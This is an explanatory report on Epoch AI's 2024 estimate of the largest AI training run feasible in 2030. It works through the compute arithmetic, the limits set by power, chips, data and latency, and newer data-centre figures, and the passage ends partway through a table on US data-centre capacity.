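# Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of the largest feasible AI training run in 2030

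## What the estimate says and the terms needed to read it

On 20 August 2024, Epoch AI, an independent nonprofit research institute founded in 2021 that tracks and forecasts AI development, published an estimate of how large a single AI training run could be in 2030. The paper, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, was written by Jaime Sevilla, Tamay Besiroglu, Ben Cottier, Josh You, Edu Roldán, Pablo Villalobos and Ege Erdil. The computation used to train the largest AI models had been growing about fourfold a year, and the paper examines whether that growth could technically continue to the end of the decade. It considers four possible constraints: electric power, chip manufacturing, the supply of training data, and latency, meaning the unavoidable delays inside the computation itself. It concludes that a training run of about 2e29 FLOP (a unit explained below) will likely be feasible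 by 2030, which is roughly where the fourfold trend leads. Power would probably limit growth first, followed by chips.

"Feasible" here means that a developer willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars could get the electricity, chips and other inputs the training run would need. Epoch AI briefly discussed whether any developer will choose to spend that much, but otherwise left the question outside the scope of its work.

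### FLOP, training runs and H100-equivalents

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, meaning one addition or one multiplication. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two FLOP under the conventions in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for the institute's database of AI models. A training run is one continuous process of fitting a single model on a set of chips, and its size is the total number of FLOP in it. These totals are so large that people in the field write them in the form 2e29, meaning a 2 followed by 29 zeros. Speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s.

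The reference chip for speed is the H100, an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU) that was the most advanced AI chip in wide use in mid-2024. Its peak speed is about 1e15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. A single H100 running nonstop at that speed would need more than 600 years to do the computation used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Developers therefore spread a training run over thousands of chips. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s for 72 days.

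Companies own chips of different makes and ages, so the number of chips is a poor measure of their total computing power. Epoch AI instead measures a stock of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same combined speed at 16-bit precision. For example, Microsoft appears to have held about 600,000 chips before its 2024 expansion. Assuming they were a mixture of generations, they amount to about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

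### Parameters, tokens and the two relations between them

A training run adjusts a model's parameters, the numerical values that determine how it turns an input into an output. It adjusts them to fit data, and for a language model the data is text cut into tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, on average about three-quarters of one. With N for the number of parameters, D for the number of tokens and C for the training compute in FLOP, the first relation is

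C = 6ND

The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or two FLOP. Working out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many operations, or four more FLOP. This holds for "dense" models, which use every parameter on every token. For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, Epoch AI counts only the active ones.

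C = 6ND leaves open how to divide a given amount of compute between a bigger model and more data. For that Epoch AI uses the Chinchilla rule, which takes its name from a DeepMind model of 2022. According to the rule, compute does the most good at about 20 tokens per parameter:

D = 20N

Under the rule, a model with 1 billion parameters needs 20 billion tokens, so the training run takes 6 × 1e9 × 2e10 = 1.2e20 FLOP. A model ten times bigger also needs ten times as much data, so the compute grows a hundredfold, to 1.2e22 FLOP. Together, the two relations give C = 120N² = 0.3D², so any one of the three quantities determines the other two.

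Epoch AI estimates that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text after deduplication, and calculates that training on all of it would require a model with 25 trillion parameters and 7.5e28 FLOP. A run of 2e29 FLOP would require a model with about 41 trillion parameters and about 820 trillion tokens of data.

Developers do not always follow the rule. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8e25 FLOP to train, which by the first relation gives nearly 16 trillion tokens, or 39 per parameter. A good reason to exceed the rule is that a smaller model trained on more data costs less to use. Epoch AI acknowledged this practice but left it out for simplicity, so every conversion between data and compute in the estimate assumes 20 tokens per parameter.

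A batch is the set of tokens that the chips process in parallel before updating the model's parameters and starting on the next set. Batch size matters mainly for latency. GPT-4's largest batches may have contained 60 million tokens, though this is speculation. At that size, a run of 2e29 FLOP would need almost 14 million updates, one after another. To finish within nine months, the longest duration in the assumed range, the run could spend no more than about 1.7 seconds on each update.

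### How large 2e29 FLOP is

Epoch AI compares its estimate of 2e29 FLOP with the training of OpenAI's language models. GPT-2, from 2019, took about 2e21 FLOP to train, and GPT-4 took about 2e25, or 10,000 times as much. A run of 2e29 FLOP would be 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's and about 5,000 times larger than that of Llama 3.1 405B, which at about 4e25 FLOP was among the largest known runs when the estimate came out. Epoch AI suggests that the gain in ability might be as drastic as the step from GPT-2's rudimentary text to GPT-4's problem-solving.

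The GPT-4 figure is uncertain because it relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of training. Epoch AI labels it "speculative", meaning it could be off by a factor of about 30 in either direction. An error in it would change the 10,000-fold comparison but not the 2e29 estimate, because the projection to 2030 starts from Llama. Llama's 3.8e25, multiplied by 4.1 for each of the six years from 2024 to 2030, gives 1.8e29, which rounds to 2e29.

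That product is the on-trend run, the size a training run would reach if past growth continued. The feasible run is a separate quantity, which Epoch AI worked out from limits on power, chips, data and latency. Both come to the same round number, so it is easy to misread the report as making only one calculation.

The growth rate comes from a separate Epoch AI study, which used data up to May 2024 and found that the compute of notable models had grown 4.1x a year since 2010 (90% interval: 3.7x to 4.6x). Models that ranked among the ten largest at their release grew faster over the whole period, at 5.3x a year, but their growth slowed to about 4.2x around 2018. Epoch AI recommended "4-5x" as a summary, and the 2030 estimate uses the lower end. Over six years, 4x a year compounds to a factor of about 4,100, and 5x a year to about 15,600. Epoch AI's regularly updated dashboard, *Trends in AI*,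 gives a rate of 5x a year for frontier language models since 2020.

Even 4x a year is fast compared with other technologies. Epoch AI compares it with mobile phone use, which doubled each year at its fastest in the 1980s, and human genome sequencing, which grew 3.3x a year between 2008 and 2015. But it is slower than the growth from GPT-2 to GPT-4, when OpenAI increased its training compute 10,000-fold in four years, or about 10x a year. Epoch AI attributes such rapid growth to language models starting small and catching up, until about 2020, with the largest AI systems of other kinds. At 4x a year, another 10,000-fold increase would take a little over six and a half years from GPT-4's release in March 2023, until around the end of 2029.

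### The four limits

For each of the four constraints, Epoch AI estimates how large a training run would be possible in 2030 if that constraint were the only limit. It gives each estimate as an 80% interval, the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile of a probability distribution. Epoch AI therefore assigns a 10% chance to the true value being below the range and a 10% chance to it being above.

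| Limit | What sets it | Largest run in 2030, 80% interval (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Electricity for data centres in the United States | 2e28 to 2e30 | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chips | Output of AI chips up to 2030 | 1e29 to 5e30 | 5,000 to 250,000 |
| Data | Text, images and video to train on | 6e28 to 2e32 | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Latency | Delays that no number of extra chips removes | 3e30 to 1e32 | 150,000 to 5 million |

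The power limit is the largest run that one developer could supply with electricity, either at a single site or across data centres in several regions training the same model. The chip limit is the largest run possible on the chips that one developer could devote to training, after other firms take their share and the developer uses some of its own to serve users. For the data limit, Epoch estimates how many tokens of human-made material will be available, counting images and video as an equivalent number of text tokens, and converts the total into FLOP with the two relations above. The latency limit arises because training processes batches one after another. Each update takes a minimum time, and larger models need more updates that each take longer, so beyond some size a run cannot finish in the months allowed.

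A run needs all four inputs at once, so the lowest of the four limits sets its maximum size. If power limits a run to 2e29 FLOP, a latency limit of 3e30 doesn't make a larger run possible. Epoch AI concluded that power is likely to bind first, followed by chip manufacturing capacity. It called data the most uncertain of the four constraints and latency a distant one. This ranking depends on the whole distribution for each constraint. By the low ends of the intervals alone, data, at 6e28, would be a tighter constraint than chips, at 1e29.

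Epoch AI words its headline estimate slightly differently from place to place. It writes in one sentence that runs of 2e29 FLOP "will likely be feasible", and in the next that it is "very likely possible" to exceed GPT-4 by the factor that separates GPT-4 from GPT-2, which is the same amount of compute. Elsewhere it writes "up to 2e29 FLOP". It doesn't give a numerical probability with any of these wordings, and that probability depends on how it combined the four distributions.

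### What kind of estimate it is

Epoch AI calculated the four intervals with a model based largely on public projections, including chip foundries' expansion plans and electricity providers' growth forecasts, and on other industry data and its own earlier research. Where this evidence was thin, Epoch AI guessed, and it describes its choice of inputs as informed by "evidence we could find and our own guesses and intuitions". For each input, it chose a 10th, a 50th and a 90th percentile and fitted a distribution to the three. It then combined the inputs by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation with values drawn at random from those distributions. Epoch AI also published the code, with the default inputs and their sources.

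Epoch AI calls its supply estimates conservative, and two omissions do lower the results. The power limit assumes that nobody expands the electricity supply beyond what utilities and independent analysts already forecast. The data limit leaves out synthetic data, which AI models generate to train other models. Epoch AI warns, however, that its latency figure might be too optimistic.

The chip and data limits are worldwide, but the power limit's range of 2e28 to 2e30 counts only electricity in the United States. Epoch AI noted that developers might prefer other countries. Chinese providers had installed more than a terawatt of generating capacity in the preceding decade, close to the total installed in the United States (about 1,200 gigawatts), and the United Arab Emirates has a friendly regulatory process for securing power.

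## How a stock of hardware becomes one training run

The power limit starts from gigawatts and the chip limit from factory output, but both have to end in FLOP. Epoch AI uses one conversion for the two of them. It estimates how many H100-equivalents a single developer could put into one run, and then multiplies:

compute = H100-equivalents × 2e15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × duration in seconds

The 2e15 is the peak speed of an H100 with 8-bit numbers, and 0.4 is the utilisation, the share of that peak which training achieves. (The power limit needs one more input, the energy efficiency of chips, to turn gigawatts into computing speed.)

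Epoch AI's example is a six-month run, or about 1.58e7 seconds, on 16 million H100-equivalents. Each one performs 2e15 × 0.4 × 1.58e7 = 1.3e22 FLOP, so together they perform 2e29, the headline figure. A shorter run needs more chips to reach the same total. Epoch AI gives 30 million for a three-month run, and the same formula gives about 48 million for two months and about 11 million for nine. Nvidia was projected to ship up to 2 million H100s in 2024. A developer with a quarter of those could have reached 6e27 FLOP in six months, about a thirtieth of the headline figure.

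The formula multiplies its inputs, so an error in any of them throws the result off by the same proportion. It also moves the power and chip limits in the same direction by roughly the same ratio, so it probably wouldn't change which of those two binds first. It could change whether either binds before data does, because the data limit doesn't depend on hardware.

### 8-bit arithmetic

Computers store each number in a fixed count of binary digits, or bits. An 8-bit number is less precise than a 16-bit one, but a chip like the H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers, using the same power. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI expects developers to switch to 8-bit training by 2030. Its evidence in 2024 was one model, Inflection-2, and a remark by an Anthropic co-founder that 8-bit training would become standard at leading developers.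 If developers stayed with 16 bits, both limits would halve.

Epoch AI did not assume a further step to 4-bit numbers. Researchers had demonstrated 4-bit training in particular settings, but it wasn't clear that it would be useful in practice. If it worked for whole runs and doubled the speed again, the limits would double too.

The units here don't quite match, because Epoch AI counted H100-equivalents by their speed at 16 bits, then assumed they would all run at the H100's 8-bit speed. That works for a chip that also doubles its speed at 8 bits, but it overstates the speed of one that doesn't. For example, Epoch AI had a report that a cluster of up to 100,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips would reach 65e18 FLOP/s, but didn't know the number format, so it counted the cluster as either 66,000 or 33,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) instead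 defines an H100-equivalent by 8-bit speed, and counts chips with no 8-bit mode at their 16-bit speed. The stocks published in 2024 and 2026 are therefore not strictly comparable.

### The 40% utilisation

Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, so their average speed is below their peak. Epoch AI assumes an average of 40% of peak, which is close to what its baseline run, Llama 3.1 405B, achieved. At full speed, that run's 16,000 H100s would have performed about 1e26 FLOP in 72 days using 16-bit numbers. The training took 3.8e25 FLOP, or 38% of that.

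Epoch AI's more recent *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes lower utilisation when estimating the cost of training runs by two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. It uses 15% to 35% for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data. For reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and learns from how they score, it uses 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. Utilisation is lower there because much of the work is generating text, which keeps chips less busy than training on it. Both companies are small, and better-funded developers may achieve higher utilisation. But the 2024 formula has only one utilisation figure, which suits a run that is nearly all pre-training. If half of a run's chip time went to reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation and the rest ran at 40%, the average would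 be 25% and the run would be 1.6 times smaller than at 40% throughout.

Epoch AI also assumes that utilisation stays at 40% as runs grow, though it acknowledges that utilisation worsens with scale. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a three-month run of more than 2e28 FLOP, a tenth of the headline figure, could not use present hardware efficiently, for reasons related to the latency limit.

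### Why runs do not keep getting longer

A developer that can't get more chips could run the ones it has for longer. Epoch AI assumes a training run lasts two to nine months, and nine months gives 4.5 times as much compute as two on the same hardware. A two-year run would give even more, but a developer that starts later can buy better chips and use better training methods, and may finish on the same day with a better model.

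The simplest version of this argument appears in *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, a critique of Epoch AI's earlier work on the subject. A developer has a fixed budget and a deadline T years away. It buys its chips after s years and trains until the deadline. If the computing power that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g, the compute it ends up with is proportional to

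e^(gs) × (T − s)

As the developer waits, the first factor rises and the second falls. Their product is largest when T − s = 1/g, so the best length for a run is 1/g, however far off the deadline is. If chips get 32% more cost-effective a year, g is 0.281 and the best length is 42.6 months, so hardware progress alone gives developers little reason to keep runs short.

Progress in training methods is a much stronger reason to keep a run short. Epoch AI now estimates that each year better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result threefold, and hardware performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold. The longest sensible run is the reciprocal of the combined growth rate, 1/(ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months, which is Epoch AI's median (90% interval: 6.1 to 14.2 months). At those rates, a developer with two years to spend would do better to wait more than 15 months and then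 train for 8.6. For the same money, the late run would end with about 2.2 times as much effective compute as one that filled the two years.

Epoch AI looked at 38 large language models released since 2020 and found that training times had grown about 1.4x a year. At that pace, they would reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, compute will grow more slowly unless developers add chips faster.

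The critique argues that two assumptions of the model behind the 8.6-month figure are false. It found that past runs were short enough to fit all but the tightest of the model's upper bounds, but that the data did not support the model itself. The model's reasoning also fails if a developer adds new chips partway through a run. Epoch AI accepts this, so its newer calculation leaves out the effect of growing budgets. The figure is still a good reason not to expect two-year runs, but it can't reliably predict whether a particular run will last five months or ten.

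The two-to-nine-month range is reasonably consistent with all this. In 2024 Epoch AI found that training runs had been lengthening by 20% a year since 2010. At that rate, Llama's 72 days would become about seven months by 2030. The following year, Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) forecast in *Scaling Intelligence*, a white paper on AI's power needs, that this growth would slow to 10–20% a year. Starting from 100 days in 2025, that gives roughly five to eight months in 2030. Runs could be shorter if chips improve faster, which Epoch AI allowed for by statistically linking duration to growth in chip efficiency.

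### Appendix B: the share that one run can get

The remaining input is the number of chips. In Appendix B of the 2024 paper, Epoch AI estimated the share of the world's chip supply that the largest single run could get. It used the same share for power because it had better data on who owned chips than on who had power, and the two are closely linked.

Epoch AI began with the hardware stocks of the largest companies at the start of 2024, measured in H100-equivalents. The analyst firm Omdia estimated that Meta had bought 150,000 H100s by the end of 2023, and Meta planned to have the equivalent of 600,000 by the end of 2024, so Epoch AI put Meta's stock between the two. Epoch AI used the same range for Microsoft. Amazon had bought only 50,000 H100s, and its large clusters of Trainium chips were just coming into service.

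Google had the most, with 400,000 to 1.4 million. The range is wide because Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and publishes little about how many it has. Another analyst firm, TechInsights, estimated that 1.5 million TPUs shipped in 2022 and 2 million in 2023. Most of them were probably from a generation that came in a fast version and a more economical one. Nobody outside Google knew the mix, so Epoch AI let the fast version's share vary from 10% to 90%. It left out Google's Nvidia chips because Google trains its leading models on TPUs.

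Epoch AI then estimated the world total by adding 500,000 to 1.6 million H100s, other GPUs equivalent to 200,000 to 1 million H100s, and Google's TPUs. The upper figure for H100s comes from dividing Nvidia's annualised data-centre revenue of $47.5 billion by a price of $30,000 per chip. The three low ends add up to 1.1 million and the three high ends to 4 million. Epoch AI's total is narrower, at 1.5 to 3.5 million, which makes sense because the three parts are unlikely to be all low or all high at once.

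Dividing Google's stock by the total gives a share of about 33%. The geometric midpoints of the two ranges, about 0.75 million and 2.3 million, give the same result. Epoch AI gave this share a range of 20% to 50%. It then assumed that 80% of Google's chips would go to training, which leaves 26% of the world's stock for one run, with a range of 16% to 40%.

The 80% figure for training assumes that inference, the running of finished models for users, takes as much compute as training those models did and happens in the year after training. If training takes one unit of compute in 2029 and grows fourfold, then in 2030 training takes four units and inference on the 2029 models takes one, so training gets four-fifths of the total. Epoch AI instead gives inference "one-quarter of total compute" and training three-quarters, then concludes in the next sentence that training gets 80%. A three-to-one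 split would mean that training had grown only threefold. The slip hardly matters, since using 75% would lower the final share only from 26% to 25%.

The growth rate itself matters more. If training grows by a factor of k each year, its share of the total under this argument is k/(k + 1), so a slowdown to 2x a year would cut that share from 80% to 67%.

The published ranges don't quite agree. Epoch AI's summary says one company could gather 10% to 40% of supply, while a footnote says 16% to 40%. The discussion of chips uses 10% to 40% for ownership alone, before subtracting the share used for inference. Using 10% instead of 16% would reduce the low end of a limit by a factor of 1.6.

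### Newer evidence on the share

Appendix B treats a company's chips as available to its AI developers, but later data show that the gap between what a company owns and what its developers can use can be large. Epoch AI found that the share of the world's AI compute held by the five largest owners (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts Google's share at about a quarter at the end of 2025, somewhat below the 33% in Appendix B.

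Much of the AI compute Google owns does not go to Google DeepMind, the division that builds its leading models. About half serves Google's cloud business, including outside customers such as Anthropic, and some of the rest runs advertising and recommendation systems. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that DeepMind gets about 46% of the working chips, with a range of 32% to 67% that reflects a lot of guesswork.

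The largest user may not be Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI narrowly ahead at the end of 2025, with 1.74 million H100-equivalents to DeepMind's 1.58 million, though the ranges overlap heavily. OpenAI's chips made up 10% to 15% of the world's working total. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30%, which is less than the 33% that Appendix B assigns to a single developer.

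That gap may close by 2030. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled. As an illustration, Epoch AI supposed that the top two developers started with 20% of the world total and kept growing at those rates. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five, so Appendix B's 33% for one company could turn out to be low. More recent figures in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* show a similar pattern. Compute spending is growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI, while the computing power of chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5x. Epoch AI doubts that the leading developers can keep outgrowing the total supply, because they would eventually absorb most of it.

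The 80% for training looks further from current practice. According to the 2025 work with EPRI, AI power is split about equally between training, experiments and inference. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research and development, which includes experiments as well as training. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that about 40% of Google's compute went to DeepMind's training, a figure that presumably also covers research.

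If the 80% were one-third instead, a run would get 11% of the world's chips rather than 26%, and the limit would fall by a factor of 2.4.

| Assumption | Company's share of world compute | Portion used for one run | Share in one run | Reduction in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appendix B | 33% | 80% | 26% | none |
| Appendix B, with one-third for training | 33% | 33% | 11% | 2.4 times |
| OpenAI's share at end-2025 | 10–15% | 80% | 8–12% | 2.2 to 3.3 times |
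| OpenAI's share, with one-third for training | 10–15% | 33% | 3–5% | 5 to 8 times |

If the share were 2.4 times smaller, the central estimate of the chip limit would fall from 9e29 to about 4e29 FLOP, still above the headline 2e29. The power limit has less margin. Epoch AI's central estimate of 8 GW for a run spread over several sites would fall to a little over 3 GW. A single large campus could supply as much, and Epoch AI estimated campus sizes without using the share, so running on one campus would partly offset the drop.

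Actual runs have used even smaller shares. The H100s that trained Llama 3.1 405B were between 3% and 11% of what Epoch AI estimated Meta owned at the start of that year. In late 2024, Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for its next models, about 15% of its AI compute at the time. At OpenAI, the final training runs for all the models it released accounted for only 9.6% of its research and development compute spending in 2024. The comparable figures were 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax.

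The spending figures are totals for a year, but the formula uses the share of chips in use during a run. OpenAI spent about $500 million on final runs in 2024, or 7% of the $6.8 billion it reportedly spent on cloud computing. A single run that occupied 28% of a company's chips for three months would also use 7% of the year's compute, if the stock of chips stayed constant. The share during a run can therefore be much larger than the share for the year. The equal three-way split is probably an average over time too.

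Epoch AI's best reply to all of these figures is that they describe what developers choose to do, while a feasibility estimate is about what a developer could do. In 2024 it acknowledged that some companies might reserve much of their capacity for inference, but it assumed that a company planning a very large run would put most of its chips into a training cluster and use them for inference afterwards. Nothing technical prevents that. A developer could pause its experiments for a few months, and a company whose stock of chips is growing quickly could use the new ones for training first.

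But some of the other uses are hard to give up. A developer needs experiments to learn which methods are worth using in the final run, so it can do them earlier but can't skip them. Inference brings in revenue that helps pay for the chips, and Google can't easily take back capacity it has already rented to customers. A determined developer might manage to devote 80% of its hardware to training for a few months, but that share is near the top of the plausible range and doesn't fit well with Epoch AI's description of its supply estimates as conservative.

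## The power limit

The 16,000 chips that trained Llama 3.1 405B needed 27 megawatts (MW) of electrical capacity. Epoch AI estimated that a training run 5,000 times larger would need about 6 gigawatts (GW), or 6,000 MW, in 2030, and that a single developer could get about 8 GW. That margin is small compared with the uncertainty in the supply, which has an 80% interval of 2 to 45 GW.

### What a run of 2e29 FLOP needs

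An H100 chip has a power rating of 700 watts. The rest of the server and the network roughly double that, and the building's cooling and power distribution add another 20%. The product, 700 × 1.96 × 1.2, is about 1,650 watts, which Epoch AI rounds to 1,700. This is the maximum power draw per chip, including the supporting equipment, and all of Epoch AI's capacity figures are for maximum draw. Llama's 27 MW equals the average consumption of about 23,000 American households.

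If nothing else changed, a training run 5,000 times larger would need 136 GW, more than a quarter of average US electricity generation. Epoch AI expects three changes to reduce this requirement.

The GPUs used for machine learning do more computation per watt each year. Their peak FLOP/s per watt grew 1.28-fold a year between 2010 and 2024. Six more years at that rate give a factor of 4.4, which Epoch AI rounds down to 4. The switch to 8-bit numbers gives another factor of 2. Longer training runs give a factor of 3, if durations keep growing 20% a year. A longer run spreads the same energy over more days, so it needs less power at any moment.

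The three factors multiply to 24. Dividing 5,000 by 24 gives about 200, and 200 times 27 MW is between 5 and 6 GW, which Epoch AI gives as 6 GW. If the 2030 run lasted 100 days, as GPT-4's reportedly did, instead of about seven months, it would need 12 GW.

For comparison, American data centres of all kinds drew a little over 20 GW on average in 2024. Aluminium smelters, among the most power-hungry industrial plants, draw up to around 1 GW. A large one in Australia uses 850 MW.

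In their 2025 white paper, *Scaling Intelligence*, EPRI and Epoch AI redid the demand calculation with newer data. They started from about 100 MW for the largest runs of early 2025 and divided the growth in training compute by the growth in chip efficiency and in duration:

power growth = compute growth / (efficiency growth × duration growth)

With training compute growing 4.2x a year, energy efficiency 1.33x to 1.52x and training duration 1.1x to 1.2x, the power needed for the largest runs grows about 2.6x a year, with an 80% interval of 2.2x to 2.9x. Those runs would then draw 1 to 2 GW in 2028 and 4 to 16 GW in 2030.

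The 2024 figure of 6 GW is in the lower part of that range, but the two calculations describe runs of different sizes. By early 2025 xAI had trained Grok 3 with about 4e26 FLOP, ten times Llama's total. Growth of 4.2x a year for five years would bring that to about 5e29 FLOP, more than twice the headline figure of 2e29. So 6 GW still looks about right for a run of 2e29 FLOP, but low for the largest run that developers would attempt in 2030 if the trend held.

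The 2025 forecast estimates demand for power but does not model whether that demand could be met. EPRI thought it unclear whether 10 GW runs would be feasible by 2030, even across several sites. Dividing growth rates like this assumes that if runs stop getting longer, developers will build bigger clusters to compensate, but EPRI pointed out that they may instead accept slower growth in compute. The forecast therefore also extrapolates the power trend since 2018, which is growth of 2.2x a year.

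The demand figure is based on 1,700 watts per chip, which now looks slightly high. When xAI trained Grok 3, its 100,000 H100s in Memphis had a peak power capacity of around 150 MW, or 1,500 watts per chip. Using 1,500 watts lowers the demand figure by about an eighth.

### One campus

The simplest way to power a run is to put all the chips in one place. Epoch AI thought campuses of 1 to 5 GW would likely be possible by 2030, enough for runs of 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP.

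A campus can take its power directly from a nearby plant. Amazon owned a campus in Pennsylvania with a contract for up to 960 MW, 35 times what Llama needed, from the 2.5 GW nuclear plant next door. But two utilities challenged the contract and wanted to hold Amazon to the 300 MW it was already buying, arguing that the arrangement let Amazon avoid its share of the grid's costs.

Larger deals of this kind looked even harder to make. The United States had at least 27 plants above 2.5 GW, but their owners had probably committed much of the output under long-term contracts. Epoch AI found only two plants above 3 GW built since 2000, and one of them, in Florida, took about five years from permit to completion. It concluded that no plant already planned was likely to support a campus of more than 3 GW by 2030. A larger campus would have to draw power from the grid.

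Epoch AI based its estimate of what the grid could supply on Northern Virginia, which has the largest cluster of data centres in the United States. Nearly 300 data centres there had grid connections totalling about 5 GW. Dominion, the main local utility, expected its data-centre load to quadruple in fifteen years. That growth, about 10% a year, would bring the region to 9 or 10 GW by 2030. Epoch AI took this as a rough ceiling for a single campus, which is unlikely to use more power than all of Northern Virginia's data centres combined.

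The chief executive of NextEra, the largest American utility company, said that sites for 1 GW existed but that a site for 5 GW would be hard to find. The press reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were considering a campus called Stargate, which would open in 2028 and might need 5 GW by 2030. None of this is strong evidence for 5 GW, because Northern Virginia is a region rather than a single site, the Amazon contract was for less than 1 GW, and the top of the range depends on a media report about a tentative plan.

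Epoch AI writes that a 5 GW campus could perform 2e29 FLOP in a run of over 300 days, but it assumes that runs last two to nine months, and nine months is about 270 days. Its other figures imply shorter runs. A footnote gives about 7e28 FLOP for 100 days at 5 GW, which implies 285 days for 2e29 FLOP. The demand calculation, which uses 6 GW for seven months, implies about 260 days at 5 GW, and the conversion formula with 40% utilisation gives about 245. Depending on the figure used, the run falls just outside or just inside the assumed range, so reaching 2e29 FLOP on one campus takes both the largest campus and nearly the longest run. In six months, 5 GW would give about 1.5e29 FLOP.

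Measurements from 2026 make the bottom of the campus range look too low. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest site in November was New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon operates for Anthropic, with about 1,037 MW in operation. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 had 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 824 MW. These figures cover only the computing equipment. Adding the 20% that Epoch AI allowed in 2024 for cooling and distribution brings New Carlisle to more than 1.2 GW. The sites are comparable with the campuses in the 2024 estimate because Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they have the same owner or operator and are near each other, usually within 10 km.

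A gigawatt campus existed about four years before 2030. Quartz (2026), drawing on Epoch AI's research, reported that five sites of 1 GW or more would come online during 2026, but by November only New Carlisle had passed 1 GW on computing equipment alone. With overhead included, Colossus 2 had also passed 1 GW and Abilene had nearly reached it.

Since mid-2024 the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, an index of its research on the subject. If the record kept growing at that rate from New Carlisle's level, it would pass 5 GW in the second half of 2028 and reach about 14 GW by the start of 2030. Two years of data are weak evidence for that projection, though, and 14 GW would be well above the 10 GW that Epoch AI thought a single campus was unlikely to exceed.

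The computing capacity of the largest AI site has grown faster than its power, doubling every seven months. Epoch AI puts the largest site's capacity at 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 760,000 in May 2026. It expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million in July 2026 and Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana to reach 3.7 million in January 2028. Those two projections imply slower growth, with capacity doubling about every ten months.

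However, the list of future sites may be incomplete. Epoch AI (2025) found that builders can finish a gigawatt-scale data centre in two years or less, so work on some record-setting sites of 2029 and 2030 may not have begun. Epoch AI estimates these build times from satellite images, permits and company statements. They may be a little optimistic, because it dates each milestone to the earliest point at which it expects the site to have reached it.

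If Colossus 2 has reached the projected 1.1 million H100-equivalents, it could perform about 1.4e28 FLOP in six months at 40% utilisation. That would already exceed the low end of the campus range for 2030. It is less clear whether a campus will reach the 5 GW at the top of the range by then. EPRI listed plans for New Carlisle to grow eventually to 2.2 GW and for Hyperion to have 2 GW by 2030. Hyperion and a site in the United Arab Emirates might each expand to 5 GW, but neither expansion had a clear date.

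The same sites provide a check on chip efficiency. If their computing capacity doubles every seven months and their power every ten, computation per watt grows about 1.4x a year. EPRI found the same 40% annual growth among nine widely used AI chips released since 2019, but only 26% among a broader set of 47. At 40% a year, chips would become 7.5 times as efficient in six years, and a run of 2e29 FLOP would need only about 3 GW.

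But Nvidia's B200 is 62% more efficient than the H100, which came out two years earlier. That is an improvement of 27% a year. Colossus 2 is consistent with this. At 1.1 million H100-equivalents, its computing equipment would use about 860 watts for each, compared with about 1,370 watts for an H100 in the 2024 estimate, a 1.6-fold improvement. The 1.28x figure is therefore still unsettled, and if it is wrong, it is probably too low.

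### Several sites together

For a run spread over data centres in different regions, Epoch AI estimated the supply in four steps.

Epoch AI first estimated the total capacity of American data centres. They consumed over 20 GW on average, and data centres typically draw only about 40% to 60% of their rated capacity. This implies a total capacity of 33 to 50 GW, and Epoch AI used 40 GW. SemiAnalysis figures implied a similar capacity for North America, about 36 GW at the end of 2023 and 48 GW at the end of 2024.

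Data center capacity grew about 20% a year between 2019 and 2023, and builders planned to expand it by 32% a year in 2024 and 2025. Forecasts for the rest of the decade were lower. Dominion planned for 10% to 15% a year in Northern Virginia, a smaller utility there planned for 17%, and Goldman Sachs expected 15% for the country. Epoch AI considered 10% to 30% a year achievable and used 15% as its central value. At that rate, capacity would grow from 40 GW to about 90 GW in 2030.

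Most of that capacity serves ordinary websites and cloud computing. Epoch AI estimated that they used about 37 GW and that this would grow 8% a year, to almost 60 GW. That would leave about 30 GW for AI, up from about 3 GW at the end of 2023, a tenfold increase, or 47% a year.

Finally, Epoch AI allocates 26% of the AI capacity to one run, a share it derived from chip ownership. That gives the run 8 GW. Over six months, it would perform about 2.4e29 FLOP, slightly more than the headline figure.

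The weak point in the estimate is that it calculates AI's power by subtracting non-AI power from the total. Both quantities compound, so a modest change in either growth rate has a large effect on the difference. The table varies only the growth rate of the total. Its middle column shows Epoch AI's central case without rounding.

| In 2030 | Total grows 10% a year | Total grows 15% a year | Total grows 30% a year |
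|---|---|---|---|
| All US data centres | 71 GW | 93 GW | 193 GW |
| Non-AI use, growing 8% a year | 59 GW | 59 GW | 59 GW |
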